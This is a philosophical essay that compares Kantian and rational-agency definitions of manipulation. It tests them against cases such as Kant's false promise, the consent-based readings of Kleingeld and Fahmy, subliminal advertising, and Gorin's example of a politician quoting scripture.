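# Is manipulation using a person against their own interests? Kantian and rational-agency definitions compared

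## What is being defined, and the two answers

In ethics, manipulation is a way of changing what another person does, thinks or feels. People usually distinguish it from force and from honest argument, and they usually mean the word as a criticism, but philosophers disagree about what the criticism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces the subject with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X instead and has already tried giving her reasons, without success. Irving is the influencer and Tonya the target. If Y is climbing a dangerous mountain and X is staying at home, Irving might exaggerate the dangers of the climb or make Tonya feel guilty for wanting to go. He might make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his, which is gaslighting, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she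 goes, which is emotional blackmail. The entry lists ten such tactics, each of which someone could reasonably call manipulation.

Irving first tried rational persuasion: he offered Tonya considerations and left her to weigh them. If he had locked her in the house, he would have coerced her. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. By that definition, the threat to sulk looks like coercion too, so distinguishing manipulation from coercion requires another criterion. The philosopher Allen Wood offers one, which Harrison (2015) explains in *Manipulation*, a review of the essay collection in which Wood's account appeared. A coerced person either makes no choice or chooses as she does because she has no acceptable alternative. Manipulation makes alternatives less attractive without removing them, and Tonya can still climb if she puts up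 with a sulking friend.

Manipulation is not just coercion with less pressure. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives an example in which a gang member threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and a rich eccentric who enjoys toying with people offers him a million dollars for the same pair. The offer may be much harder to refuse than the threat, yet only the threat is coercive. Wood's criterion fits the example, since keeping one's shoes is an acceptable alternative to taking a million dollars, but being beaten is not an acceptable alternative to handing them over. Plenty of manipulation also involves no pressure at all, as when someone mentions his favoured option first, knowing that the order of a list affects what people pick.

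Manipulation also isn't every form of influence between persuasion and coercion. People smile at clerks and dress well for job interviews in the hope of better treatment. These acts are neither arguments nor threats, but Cohen points out that normally nobody would think of calling them manipulative.

### Identifying manipulation and judging it

Two questions about Irving are easily confused. The identification question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it, is whether he manipulates Tonya at all. The evaluation question is whether what he does is wrong, and why. Identification is in doubt if, for example, the climb would mean abandoning a sick child, because making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation when she ought to feel guilty. Evaluation is harder if Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her fears until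 she reveals where it is. Few would deny that he manipulates her, or blame him for it. On one view, his conduct is still pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, even though other considerations (here the lives saved) outweigh that wrong, so he should have preferred a cleaner method if he had one. On another view, the emergency cancels the presumption against manipulation, so there is no wrong to outweigh.

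What manipulation is and why it is wrong are distinct questions, but any answer to the second presupposes some answer to the first, and a bad pair of answers leads to absurd conclusions. For example, if every influence other than persuasion and coercion is manipulation, and manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes, then it is always wrong to smile at a clerk to influence them.

Most philosophers who take up the identification question look for a definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions. Conditions are necessary if every case of manipulation meets them, and sufficient if whatever meets them is manipulation. "If and only if" expresses both requirements. A counterexample is a case where the definition conflicts with a considered judgement, and it can show either that a condition isn't necessary or that it isn't sufficient. Two examples from Cohen illustrate this for the proposal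 that to manipulate people is to deceive them. In the first, someone at a photocopier asks to jump the queue "because I have to make some copies". The statement is true but gives no real reason, and according to research that Cohen cites, it works just as well as a real one. If this is manipulation, then deception is not necessary for it. In the second, a grumpy man lies to a passer-by, saying he has no idea whether the street leads to the market, only to avoid a conversation. He has no plans for the passer-by and no interest in how the passer-by's mind works. Deception is not sufficient for manipulation if this case doesn't count as manipulation.

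The photocopier case is the more secure of the two. Robert Noggle, whose theory Cohen criticises at length, takes every deception to be manipulation and would presumably stand by that verdict for the grumpy man. Counterexamples depend on judgements about cases, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, raise the worry that these judgements may belong to a narrow group, philosophers in rich Western societies. They also leave open whether the concept has necessary and sufficient conditions. It may have clear central cases and blurred edges, as "mountain" does. Cohen likewise expects some vagueness and does not treat a single failure as a refutation. A counterexample should count heavily against a definition if it is a central case, but only slightly if it is at the edges.

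A definition can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose Irving gaslights Tonya out of a climb that would have been the best week of her life. The definition "manipulation is harmful influence" correctly counts this as manipulation. But if the climb would have ended in disaster, the definition would not count the same gaslighting as manipulation.

Wood argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is defined as wrongful homicide, and Cohen quotes and adopts his argument. Such a definition would be the quickest way to settle identification and evaluation together. But Wood thinks moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give good reasons for condemning it, and a word that already includes the condemnation is no use for stating those facts. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate the problem with social media. When someone asks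 what is wrong with a platform, "it is manipulative" seems an informative answer, but it would be much less informative if "manipulative" already meant "wrong". Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security. Here the word seems to carry no blame, and onlookers may well admire him. Wood (1995) had earlier made the same argument about exploitation in *Exploitation*. To exploit people is to take advantage of one of their vulnerabilities, which is not wrong by definition, even though most people think it shameful.

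Wood's heckler example is weaker than the argument from explanation, because an opponent can reply that the politician did something slightly wrong to avoid something worse. The argument from explanation does not depend on a verdict about any case. However, it applies only to definitions that contain the moral verdict itself, not to those based on a feature, such as deception, that people have separate grounds for disliking.

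### The Kantian answer

Kant's ethics seems to offer a feature of that kind. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he states the Formula of Humanity, one version of what he holds to be the supreme principle of morality. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get dinner, and usually neither wrongs the other. Kant forbids using someone without the regard owed to a person. Accounts differ on what that regard requires, and in several of them it depends on what the person could consent to.

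Manipulation seems to fit the idea of using a person merely as a means. Once Irving has failed to convince Tonya, he stops treating her as someone to convince and looks for whatever will move her. Manipulators also tend to leave their targets worse off. Together, these two observations give the combined definition: A manipulates B if and only if A, in influencing B, uses B merely as a means and against B's interests. The definition has three conditions: A uses B, A does so merely as a means, and the influence makes B worse off or is likely to (the against-interests condition).

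The requirement that A uses B excludes very little. On one account in the encyclopedia's entry, using a person means doing something to or with them to achieve an end, while intending their presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a falling child does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. But nearly anyone who tries to influence a person needs that person to make a particular choice, as Irving does with Tonya. On this account, he uses her even if his only purpose is to do her good. The combined definition therefore relies mainly on "merely as a means" and "interests" to exclude cases.

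"Merely as a means" raises two difficulties. First, Kant holds that treating another person merely as a means is always wrong. Unless someone can describe the missing regard in terms of plain facts (that the target did not agree to the treatment, for example), the combined definition comes close to the kind that Wood rejects. Second, the definition also covers mugging, which is coercion. A mugger influences his victim, clearly treats her merely as a means, and leaves her poorer, so he meets all the conditions. Jongepier and Klenk make a similar point about self-interest taken alone, which cannot distinguish manipulation from coercion because coercion typically frustrates it too. Adding "without coercion" to the definition would fix this, but the distinction between manipulator and mugger would then come from the added words rather than from Kant.

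"Interests" can mean a person's welfare (how well their life goes), what they want on reflection, or their standing to set and pursue their own ends. Suppose Tonya has thought for years about climbing a mountain and on reflection wants to do it, although the most likely result is frostbite and she would be healthier and happier at home. If Irving makes her feel so guilty that she stays, she is better off but doesn't do what she wants on reflection. If she loses her nerve the night before and he plays on her vanity until she goes, she does what she wants on reflection but is worse off. In both cases he damages her standing by taking over a decision that was hers. If he instead gives her honest advice that turns out to be badly mistaken, she may end up worse off and without what she wanted, but her standing is unaffected.

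If "interests" in the combined definition means welfare, the against-interests condition is a strong claim that a single clear case of manipulation benefiting its target would refute. If it means standing, the condition is much harder to refute, but only because it seems to repeat an earlier part of the definition. Using someone merely as a means already looks like a failure to respect their standing.

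### The rational-agency answer

The rival, rational-agency answer is that A manipulates B if and only if A influences B by bypassing, corrupting or exploiting B's capacity to respond to reasons. Gorin (2014) says that if any view of manipulation is dominant, it is that manipulation must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, he argues that this view is false. By rational capacities he means roughly the abilities to check one's beliefs for logic, to weigh options against one's values, to revise both in light of new information, and to act on the result.

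The account has three versions. The strictest requires bypassing, which means producing a choice without engaging the target's reasoning at all. Gorin borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her the values of a driven scholar and remove the ones that held her back. None of Irving's tactics resembles this, because each gives Tonya something to think about, however distorted.

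A less demanding version requires only that the influencer make the target's reasoning go wrong, as in gaslighting. In another of Gorin's cases, two people are on their way to a play when one triggers the other's compulsion to check the stove. She turns back, against her own judgement of what she has most reason to do, and they miss the play, as her companion intended.

The most permissive version also counts influence that exploits a person's reasoning when it is working properly. Gorin imagines Jacques, who is sure that without God his life would have no meaning and that a meaningless life would not be worth continuing. He believes in God and is content enough. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, collects the strongest arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques reflects carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James tells no lies and exploits no bias, and Jacques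 reasons correctly from what he already believes. Even if Jacques should never have believed that a godless life was not worth living, he did not get that belief from James.

James surely seems to manipulate Jacques, and if he does, the case is awkward for rational-agency accounts. A version limited to corrupted reasoning does not cover James. One that includes exploitation does, but it then needs a way to distinguish him from a philosophy lecturer who teaches Jacques the same arguments in good faith. The obvious difference is that James is using Jacques. The combined definition readily counts this as manipulation on any ordinary view of welfare, because James uses his cousin to get an inheritance and his cousin dies.

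### Combining the two

The two families do not have to compete on every point, because Kantians often explain why manipulation is wrong and leave its definition to others. Claudia Mills, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a manipulator as interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Massimo Renzo goes further and explicitly combines the two approaches. He identifies manipulation as interference with a person's efforts to respond to reasons, and he explains its wrongness in Kantian terms, since the manipulator uses the target's own agency for the manipulator's ends.

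There is a good argument for separating the question of what manipulation is from the question of why it is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for condemning manipulation. The Kantian ground is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist ground is that it replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, who probably know most about those lives, with the choices of outsiders who know less. Both grounds apply in the same way to lies and paternalistic coercion, so although they may well explain why manipulation is wrong, they can't be used to distinguish it from the other two.

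Other theorists include both impaired thinking and self-interest in their definitions. Harrison reports that Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in that person's self-interest. Her full wording also requires that the person fall short of the ideals that govern those states.

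The remaining dispute is over which facts make an influence manipulation. In any particular case, the questions are whether the influencer used the target merely as a means, whether the influence made the target worse off and in which sense of "interests", and how it affected the target's reasoning.

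## A false promise: what it is to use someone merely as a means

To illustrate using a person merely as a means, Kant describes a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to pay it back, knowing that he never will. The lender believes him and hands over the money. *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (Kleingeld 2020) quotes Kant as writing that the lender "cannot possibly consent to my way of behaving toward him". The lender also cannot share the borrower's purpose or, in Kant's phrase, "contain the end" of the action.

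Much of the debate about the phrase "merely as a means" comes from these few lines, which are also a fair test of the combined definition. The borrower changes the lender's behavior by changing the lender's beliefs, so anyone who counts deception as manipulation will say that the borrower manipulates the lender. A good reading of "merely as a means" should therefore apply to the borrower, and for a reason connected with what makes his conduct manipulative.

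### Possible consent and shared ends

Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard take "cannot possibly" literally. On their reading, A uses B merely as a means if B cannot consent to the use, and B can consent only if B could also avert the use by refusing. The lender is free to refuse the borrower, but he would be refusing a loan, not the borrower's actual plan to keep the money. Korsgaard adds, as Kleingeld explains, that finding out the truth would not help, because a lender who sees through the promise can only pretend to accept it as a promise. Coercion fails the test more simply, because a mugger takes the money whatever his victim says. O'Neill writes that B must be able to "avert or modify" the action, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* point out, a victim who bargains the mugger down to half her money has modified his action without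 consenting to it.

A passer-by who gives CPR to a jogger who has collapsed unconscious surely doesn't use her merely as a means, even though she cannot refuse. This is the standard counterexample to a test based only on whether someone can refuse. An obvious repair is to require that the person using someone also took away their choice. The passer-by didn't, because he didn't make the jogger collapse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which one person drugs a man unconscious and another, who had no part in the drugging, sexually assaults him. The repaired test wrongly implies that the attacker doesn't use his victim merely as a means, because someone else took away the victim's choice. The test also counts some acts that look innocent as using someone merely as a means. A husband planning a surprise party lies to his sister-in-law about where he will be that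 afternoon, because she can't keep a secret from his wife. His lie leaves her no chance to refuse her part in the plan.

Defenders of possible consent can answer some of these objections. Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, distinguishes asking whether B was in fact able to refuse from asking whether the principle A acts on leaves room for refusal. The distinction matters for an example of Samuel Kerstein's, in which a passenger asks a cab driver to take him to the airport, unaware that someone has hypnotised the driver so that he can't refuse any request. The passenger would have looked for another cab if the driver had refused. Kahn takes O'Neill and Korsgaard to be judging the passenger's principle, and if so, the example doesn't count against their view. The same distinction seems to handle the case of the man who assaults a drugged stranger, since his principle leaves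 no room for refusal. It helps less with the passer-by in the park, whose principle leaves no room for refusal either.

Korsgaard's strict test also doesn't help with organ harvesting, where a surgeon kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Consent to this is possible, because a radical altruist might agree to it. Kleingeld concludes that on the strict test the surgeon does not use the victim merely as a means, even if the victim objects. The test is too easy to pass here because it requires only that consent be possible, while the wrong consists in ignoring whether the victim actually consents.

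Kant's remark about containing the end suggests a different condition, that A uses B merely as a means if B cannot share the end A pursues in using B. This must be A's immediate end. The borrower may want the money for cancer research, which the lender could support, but his immediate end is to get the money without repaying it. Whether a case meets this condition depends on what "cannot" means.

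Thomas Hill thinks it is logically impossible for the lender to share the false promisor's end, since someone who hands over money with no expectation of getting it back is giving it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lender who expects repayment but would be glad to lose the money, because a default would destroy the borrower's reputation. Lina Papadaki answers that he isn't really lending, because a lender must hope for repayment as well as expect it. She may be right about loans, but muggings raise the same problem. A woman might be on her way to give a man $100 when he pulls a gun on her and demands it, without her recognising him. It is logically possible for her to share his end of getting the $100, even though he is mugging her.

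Korsgaard suggests that B cannot share A's end if A's behaviour prevents B from choosing whether to contribute to it. The borrower's lie does this, but so does the behaviour of some hikers who are lost in the Rocky Mountains without water. They see a man who parked near them that morning and follow him to safety, keeping out of sight because they are embarrassed, so he never gets to choose whether to guide them. Few people would say that the hikers wronged him, so Papadaki adds that B must have a right to make the choice. This condition gives the right verdict, but it means that nobody can apply the test without first having a theory of rights.

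"Cannot" might also mean that sharing the end would be irrational, given B's other ends. The lender has rent to pay and groceries to buy. He can't sensibly will that the money never come back unless he gives up those plans, which he wouldn't do if he knew the facts. Fair competition is a problem for this reading. Two players who both want to be top player of the year use each other to get there, and neither can rationally will the other's success, but neither treats the other badly as long as they keep to the rules.

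Kerstein, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, observes that the sister-in-law can share the end of keeping the party secret, and suggests that this may be why lying to her seems innocent. This observation leads to a hybrid of the two ideas, on which A uses B merely as a means if B can neither consent to the use nor share A's immediate end. The hybrid fits the cases so far well. The lender and the drugged man can do neither. The jogger can share the end of staying alive, the stranger on the mountain can share the hikers' end of getting down, and the competitors could have declined to play.

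Self-defence is harder for this account to explain. Two muggers attack a man, who shoves one of them into the other and runs. The mugger he shoves had no say in this and can't share the man's end of escaping, but the man seems to do nothing wrong. Lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding raises the same kind of worry. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard says that one of the great difficulties with Kant's moral philosophy is that it seems to leave people powerless in the face of evil. According to *How to Treat Persons*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Kerstein's book of that name, Kerstein responds by giving up Kant's absolute prohibition and holding that using someone merely as a means is only pro tanto wrong.

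That is a reasonable answer in ethics. The combined definition has a separate problem because it needs both necessary and sufficient conditions, and Kerstein offers only sufficient ones.

### Making the use depend on consent

Other philosophers look to what B actually agreed to. On the simplest version of this view, A uses B merely as a means if B has not consented to the use. The lender agreed to make a loan, but he could not consent to the borrower's real purpose without knowing what it was.

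Kleingeld objects to the simple form with the case of a genocidal dictator. She selects members of the group she is exterminating for dangerous medical experiments that promise to benefit the rest of humanity. One of them, a utilitarian, genuinely consents because he thinks the benefits far outweigh his own agony. The dictator laughs when she hears of it. It would be odd to say that she uses everyone except this man merely as a means, because she treats him just as she treats the others and would have done so even if he had refused.

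Kleingeld therefore moves the condition from the person used to the user. On her view, A uses B merely as a means if and only if A uses B for A's own ends and does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this conditional on B's genuine and actual consent to serving that end in that way. The dictator uses someone merely as a means because consent plays no part in her decision. The borrower does too, because the plan depends on the lender not knowing what he would be agreeing to. A political campaign would do the same if it never considered what its voters would accept.

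She also argues from Kant's text. Kant first says that the lender does not contain the borrower's end, and only then that the lender cannot. She reads the impossibility as Kant's explanation of why consent is missing in this case. Elsewhere Kant says that an employer who takes on a servant needs the servant to will it too, which requires actual agreement.

Kleingeld answers several critics in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024). One of them, Claudia Blöser, imagines a dictator who experiments only on people who consent, because that saves her the trouble of dealing with resistance. Kleingeld replies that the phrase "as a matter of moral principle" is meant to exclude this kind of respect for consent. A dictator who respects consent because it is convenient would stop respecting it when it became inconvenient.

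Irina Schumski asks whether it is enough for A to believe that B consents. Kleingeld replies with examples of two medical researchers. Immanuela takes proper care to get consent from all her trial subjects, but one subject's identical twin impersonates her and signs in her place. Immanuela has not used that subject merely as a means. Maleficent runs her trial without asking anyone for consent. She uses her subjects merely as means, even though, unknown to her, they have all given their consent to her own twin, who kept the records. But if a man believes that a woman consents to sex only because he has failed to take her "no" seriously, he is responsible for his mistake, and it does not excuse him.

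Kleingeld's treatment of the jogger has changed somewhat. In 2020 she argued that a well-meaning rescuer does not use the jogger at all, and so can't be using her merely as a means. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, finds this hard to accept, since the rescuer's end is to save the jogger and he can't do that without her. In 2024 Kleingeld adds that rescuers may presume consent unless they have evidence against it, such as a living will. Similarly, she says that a doctor who can save an unconscious emergency patient only with an experimental treatment may presume consent to the treatment but not to the use of the patient's data, which researchers should remove if the patient later objects.

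These points are sensible, but they extend "actual consent" to include some consent that nobody has given. Trivial cases create pressure to extend it further. Fahmy borrows one from Japa Pallikkathayil, in which someone looks out of the window to see whether the pedestrians are wearing coats before deciding what to put on. He uses the pedestrians without thinking to make this conditional on their agreement. Kleingeld could say that he may presume their agreement. But to know when such a presumption is fair, we would probably need to know what people are entitled to object to.

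The word "genuine" causes a problem for the combined definition in particular. Kleingeld says that apparent consent may not be real if it results from deceit, misunderstanding or manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely take manipulation to undermine the validity of consent. This is harmless in an account of Kant, but it would make a definition of manipulation circular. Suppose Irving flatters Tonya until she agrees to let him plan her weekend. Whether she genuinely consents depends on whether the flattery was manipulation, which is what the definition was supposed to settle. The way to avoid the circle is to describe genuine consent without mentioning manipulation: Tonya is competent, she understands what Irving is doing and why, and nothing he has done has distorted her judgement. But those are largely conditions on her reasoning, so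 the Kantian definition would be taking them from the rational-agency definition.

### Duties instead of consent

Fahmy thinks consent is the wrong basis for a general test. On her account, A uses B merely as a means if and only if A uses B as a means and, in doing so, violates a duty that A owes to B. Some duties are consent-sensitive, which means B can release A from them. People may not take each other's money or hit each other, but they can agree to a loan or a boxing match. The borrower violates a consent-sensitive duty, because the lender's agreement to a loan doesn't release him from the duty not to take the money for good. Other duties are consent-insensitive. Fahmy argues that A may not kill B, or treat B with contempt, as a means to some optional end of A's, even with B's voluntary and informed agreement. She adapts the legal theorist Victor Tadros's idea that if it would be wrong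 for B to do something to herself for a certain purpose, B's consent does not make it right for A to do it to her for a similar purpose.

The troublesome cases then become easy. The rescuer has a duty to help the jogger. A police officer who arrests a suspect without his consent violates no duty to him if she uses no more force than her office allows. The man at the window violates no duty to the pedestrians, unless people in a public street have some claim not to be looked at.

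Kahn objects to the consent readings on different grounds, arguing that they can't be what Kant meant. Kant thought that a servile person could agree to serve merely as a means to someone else's ends, and that unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means even if both are willing. This objection matters less to someone who wants a workable condition for a definition of manipulation.

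One drawback of Fahmy's account, which she accepts, is that nobody can use it to find out whether A uses B merely as a means without already knowing what A owes B. She compares this to wrongful coercion, which can't be identified just by knowing that A threatened B and that B felt she had no choice. If "merely as a means" is understood this way, the combined definition defines manipulation as influence that violates a duty to the target and goes against the target's interests. Manipulation would then be wrong by definition, which is what Wood objects to. Kerstein avoids moral terms as far as he can, and his reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises him for this, arguing that Kantian principles need moral content if people are to apply them intelligently.

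Of these readings, Kleingeld's probably suits the combined definition best, because it gives necessary and sufficient conditions and because whether someone makes his plans depend on another person's agreement is a fact about how he reasons. It still doesn't resolve the problem with "genuine".

### Whether the lender has to lose

In Kant's story the lender loses his money, but none of the readings requires this loss for the borrower to have used him merely as a means. Suppose a court later orders the borrower to repay the loan with generous interest, so that the lender comes out ahead. The lender still had no chance to refuse what the borrower was really doing when he handed over the money. He hadn't consented to it, the borrower hadn't made his plan depend on consent, and the borrower still violated a duty to him. The end-sharing condition, in the version about irrationality, comes closest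 to a test of interests, since it depends on whether A's success would frustrate B's own ends. But it concerns the result A aims at, whatever happens afterwards, and B's ends may not be good for B.

In some of Kleingeld's examples, the person used merely as a means clearly benefits. A would-be hero who wants to be famous roams the parks looking for joggers to resuscitate. He saves a woman's life, but uses her merely as a means to his own glory. Kleingeld considers the rescue itself permissible. She compares the hero to Kant's shopkeeper, who is right to charge children the proper price but does so for the wrong reason, that it is good for business. Her critic Oliver Sensen gives the example of a man who physically moves other people about for his own purposes and happens to do them good, and Kleingeld replies that the man should have asked them.

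The against-interests condition therefore adds something to "merely as a means", at least if interests are a matter of welfare. But even in Kant's own example, it is doubtful that this is a good addition. After the court order, a defender of the combined definition can say that the lender was likely to lose, which is enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose, then, that the lender has an insurance policy that pays out more than the loan if the borrower defaults, and that the borrower knows this. The lie will now probably leave the lender better off. Since the borrower uses the same words and they work on the lender in the same way, it is hard to see why he isn't manipulating the lender now if he was before.

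The defender could say instead that the lender would not, on reflection, want a profit he got by being lied to. That may be true of this lender, but other lenders would welcome the profit. The defender could also take "interests" to mean the lender's standing, which the borrower damages with or without the insurance. This would preserve the verdict, but the condition would then add little to "merely as a means".

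### Thieves, surgeons and trial subjects

The combined definition also has to exclude people who use others merely as means without manipulating them. Immediately after the false promise, Kant mentions attacks on freedom and property as clearer cases of using someone merely as a means. Fahmy describes a thief who opens an unlocked car and takes a shopping bag from the passenger seat. She doubts that Kleingeld can say the thief uses the owner, since he need not think about her. Kleingeld replies that using a person's belongings for one's own purposes is a way of using the person, as using a stolen kidney would be. If Kleingeld is right, the thief uses the owner merely as a means and leaves her poorer. The surgeon who harvests organs also uses his victim merely as a means, and kills him. A researcher like Maleficent might slip a dangerous trial drug into her patients' drips. All three act against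 their victims' interests without manipulating them.

The definition does require A to influence B, but "influence" needs narrowing, because in a loose sense the surgeon influences his victim a great deal. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. If "influence" means getting someone to do, think or feel something, then the definition excludes the thief, the surgeon and the researcher. They don't need any response from their victims and would rather their victims noticed nothing.

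Other trials are harder to exclude. Suppose guards order prisoners at gunpoint to swallow an experimental drug, which makes them ill. The prisoners do something they were not inclined to do, and the guards plainly use them merely as means. This is coercion, so the definition needs the same exception here as for mugging. Wood's test of acceptable alternatives provides that exception without any claim about how well the prisoners reason.

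But even this is not enough. Imagine a café owner on a hot walking trail who secretly dismantles the only drinking fountain so that walkers will buy his bottled water. He gets them to do something they weren't inclined to do, he doesn't care whether they would agree to it, and they end the day poorer. He threatens nobody, and a walker who refuses to pay will only be thirsty for the last mile. He has played a mean trick and perhaps manipulated the situation, but he doesn't seem to have manipulated the walkers.

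To analyse this case, we need the distinction that Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* draws between two kinds of influence. One works from the outside by altering a person's circumstances, like herding cattle. The other works on the person "from the inside" and is more like riding a horse. Noggle reserves the word "manipulation" for the second kind. According to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), Noggle's definition concerns intentional influence on the recipient's attitudes.

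Still, the café owner affects the walkers' attitudes too, since they correctly come to believe that there is no free water on the trail. The lender's new belief that he will get his money back is false, because the borrower has changed the belief without changing the fact it is about. To include the borrower and exclude the café owner, the definition needs a condition on how the target's beliefs, desires or emotions respond to the target's situation. That is a claim about the target's reasoning, which the combined definition was meant to avoid. The claim is fairly weak, since it doesn't require bypassing. It also leaves the case of James and Jacques unsettled, because James acts directly on his cousin's attitudes but does so with good arguments.

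A last change to Kant's example supports the same conclusion. Suppose the lender sees that the promise is false but hands over the money anyway, because he is fond of the borrower and happy to make it a gift. On Kleingeld's reading, the borrower still uses the lender merely as a means, as Maleficent did with the subjects who had secretly agreed. The borrower's request prompted the gift, and the lender is poorer for it, so on a welfare reading of "interests" the combined definition counts this as manipulation. But the borrower tried to manipulate the lender and failed, because the lender did not believe the lie and it had no effect on him.

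## A subliminal message and a politician's Bible quotations: bypassing reason

Suppose a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the message works as people commonly believe such messages do. A woman in the audience gets up and buys a Coke. She hasn't asked herself whether she is thirsty or whether the drink is worth the price, and if a friend asks why she bought it, she will have to make up a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this kind of advert as a clear case of manipulation. It is also the clearest case for the strictest rational-agency account, which counts an influence as manipulation if and only if it bypasses the target's reasoning altogether.

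The account seems to give the right verdict here, and for the right reason. If the message were "Drink Water" and came from a health ministry, the woman would probably be better off if she obeyed it. But it would work on her in the same way, so it would be odd to call only one of the two messages manipulation.

Real subliminal messages probably do far less. According to the encyclopedia, popular writing and some philosophical writing almost certainly wildly exaggerate the effectiveness of subliminal advertising, hypnosis and behavioural conditioning. The example still works, because a definition should also give the right verdict on imagined cases. The other standard examples of complete bypassing resemble the dean's brainwashing of Beth. In one that Gorin cites from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man named Black has equipment that lets him control another person's brain and so determine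 what that person chooses. If the strict account counts only influences like these as manipulation, it implies that people have hardly ever manipulated one another.

Bypassing someone's reason may not be enough to manipulate them. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions a passenger who yells to warn the driver about an accident, which is an intentional influence that nobody would object to. The driver may well brake before he has time to think, but the passenger hasn't manipulated him. A defender of the bypassing view could answer that the driver's reflex comes from years of learning what to do in danger, so it does involve his reasoning. But if trained habits count as reasoning, a habit of buying Coke at the cinema could count too.

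### Jones and the religious vote

In "Election", Gorin's main case against the strict account, Jones is running for President of the United States and needs the support of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes scripture when he argues for his platform in public, although he is very sceptical that God exists or that scripture is true. Some religious conservatives vote for him largely because the quotations make them think he is like them.

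Two of the rational capacities on Gorin's list matter here: revising beliefs in light of new information, and weighing options against one's own values. His argument runs as follows:

1. An influence bypasses someone's rational capacities only if it does not engage them at all.
2. Jones manipulates the voters who support him because of his quotations.
3. The quotations win these votes only because the voters take them as a sign that Jones shares their outlook, and take that as a reason to vote for him.
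4. Drawing this inference, and weighing it against their own values, engages the voters' rational capacities.
5. So Jones manipulates the voters without bypassing their rational capacities.
6. So bypassing is not necessary for manipulation.

Gorin supports step 3 by pointing out that Jones would not have quoted scripture if he had thought religious conservatives incapable of the inference. Step 2 rests on a judgement about the case, and Gorin calls the step only plausible. One reply to the objection that Jones merely deceives the voters is that he has plans for them and has thought carefully about what will move them, unlike Cohen's grumpy man, who lied only to avoid a conversation.

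Voting for a man because he quotes the Bible can count as reasoning, as step 4 requires, even if it might seem too unthinking. A candidate's faith is some evidence of what he will do in office about things these voters care about, and relying on it is not so different from relying on his record. The voters go wrong because they start from a false premise that Jones gave them.

Gorin thinks the natural response is to drop the demand for complete bypassing and look for whatever else is troubling about what Jones does.

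### Influence the target does not notice

Perhaps an influence only has to go unnoticed to bypass reason, since the target can still reason but can't consider the influence itself. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early version of this idea in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took manipulation to be covert in that the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her.

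Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an especially influential recent version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision.

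This definition fits the cinema advert and seems to fit Jones too. His voters hear every quotation and know that he wants their votes, but they can't understand how the quotations influence them because they don't know that he is a sceptic. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. In their example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house pretends that the partner's mother is coming to visit. They say the partner then makes a rational decision based on a false belief, which is also a fair description of Jones's voters.

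Klenk objects that a test of hidden influence counts too much as manipulation. Research on heuristics and biases suggests that many ordinary decisions come from processes people are not conscious of, and these processes often seem legitimate. The objection works against the slogan that manipulation is hidden influence, but it is weaker against the full definition, which also requires someone to intend the influence and to exploit a vulnerability. A job candidate who dresses up for an interview probably doesn't meet the full definition, because an interviewer who wonders why she likes him can easily think of the suit. Still, the full definition depends heavily on what "vulnerability" means, because if every mental shortcut is a vulnerability, Klenk's objection applies to it too.

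The definition also seems to exclude some manipulation. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing. The buyers know what the agent is doing, and the smell draws them in anyway. Open pressure, such as nagging or a guilt trip, raises the same problem.

Susser and colleagues reply that they suspect the manipulator in cases of open temptation or guilt has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Strictly speaking, they would say that the manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of the strategy, because once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like anything else that bears on the decision.

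Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, finds this implausible. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking him to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. On the hidden-influence view, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the buyer notices. Klenk thinks it should depend on what the salesman does. He adds that the view places some responsibility on victims, who could have prevented the manipulation by being more alert, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating the manipulators.

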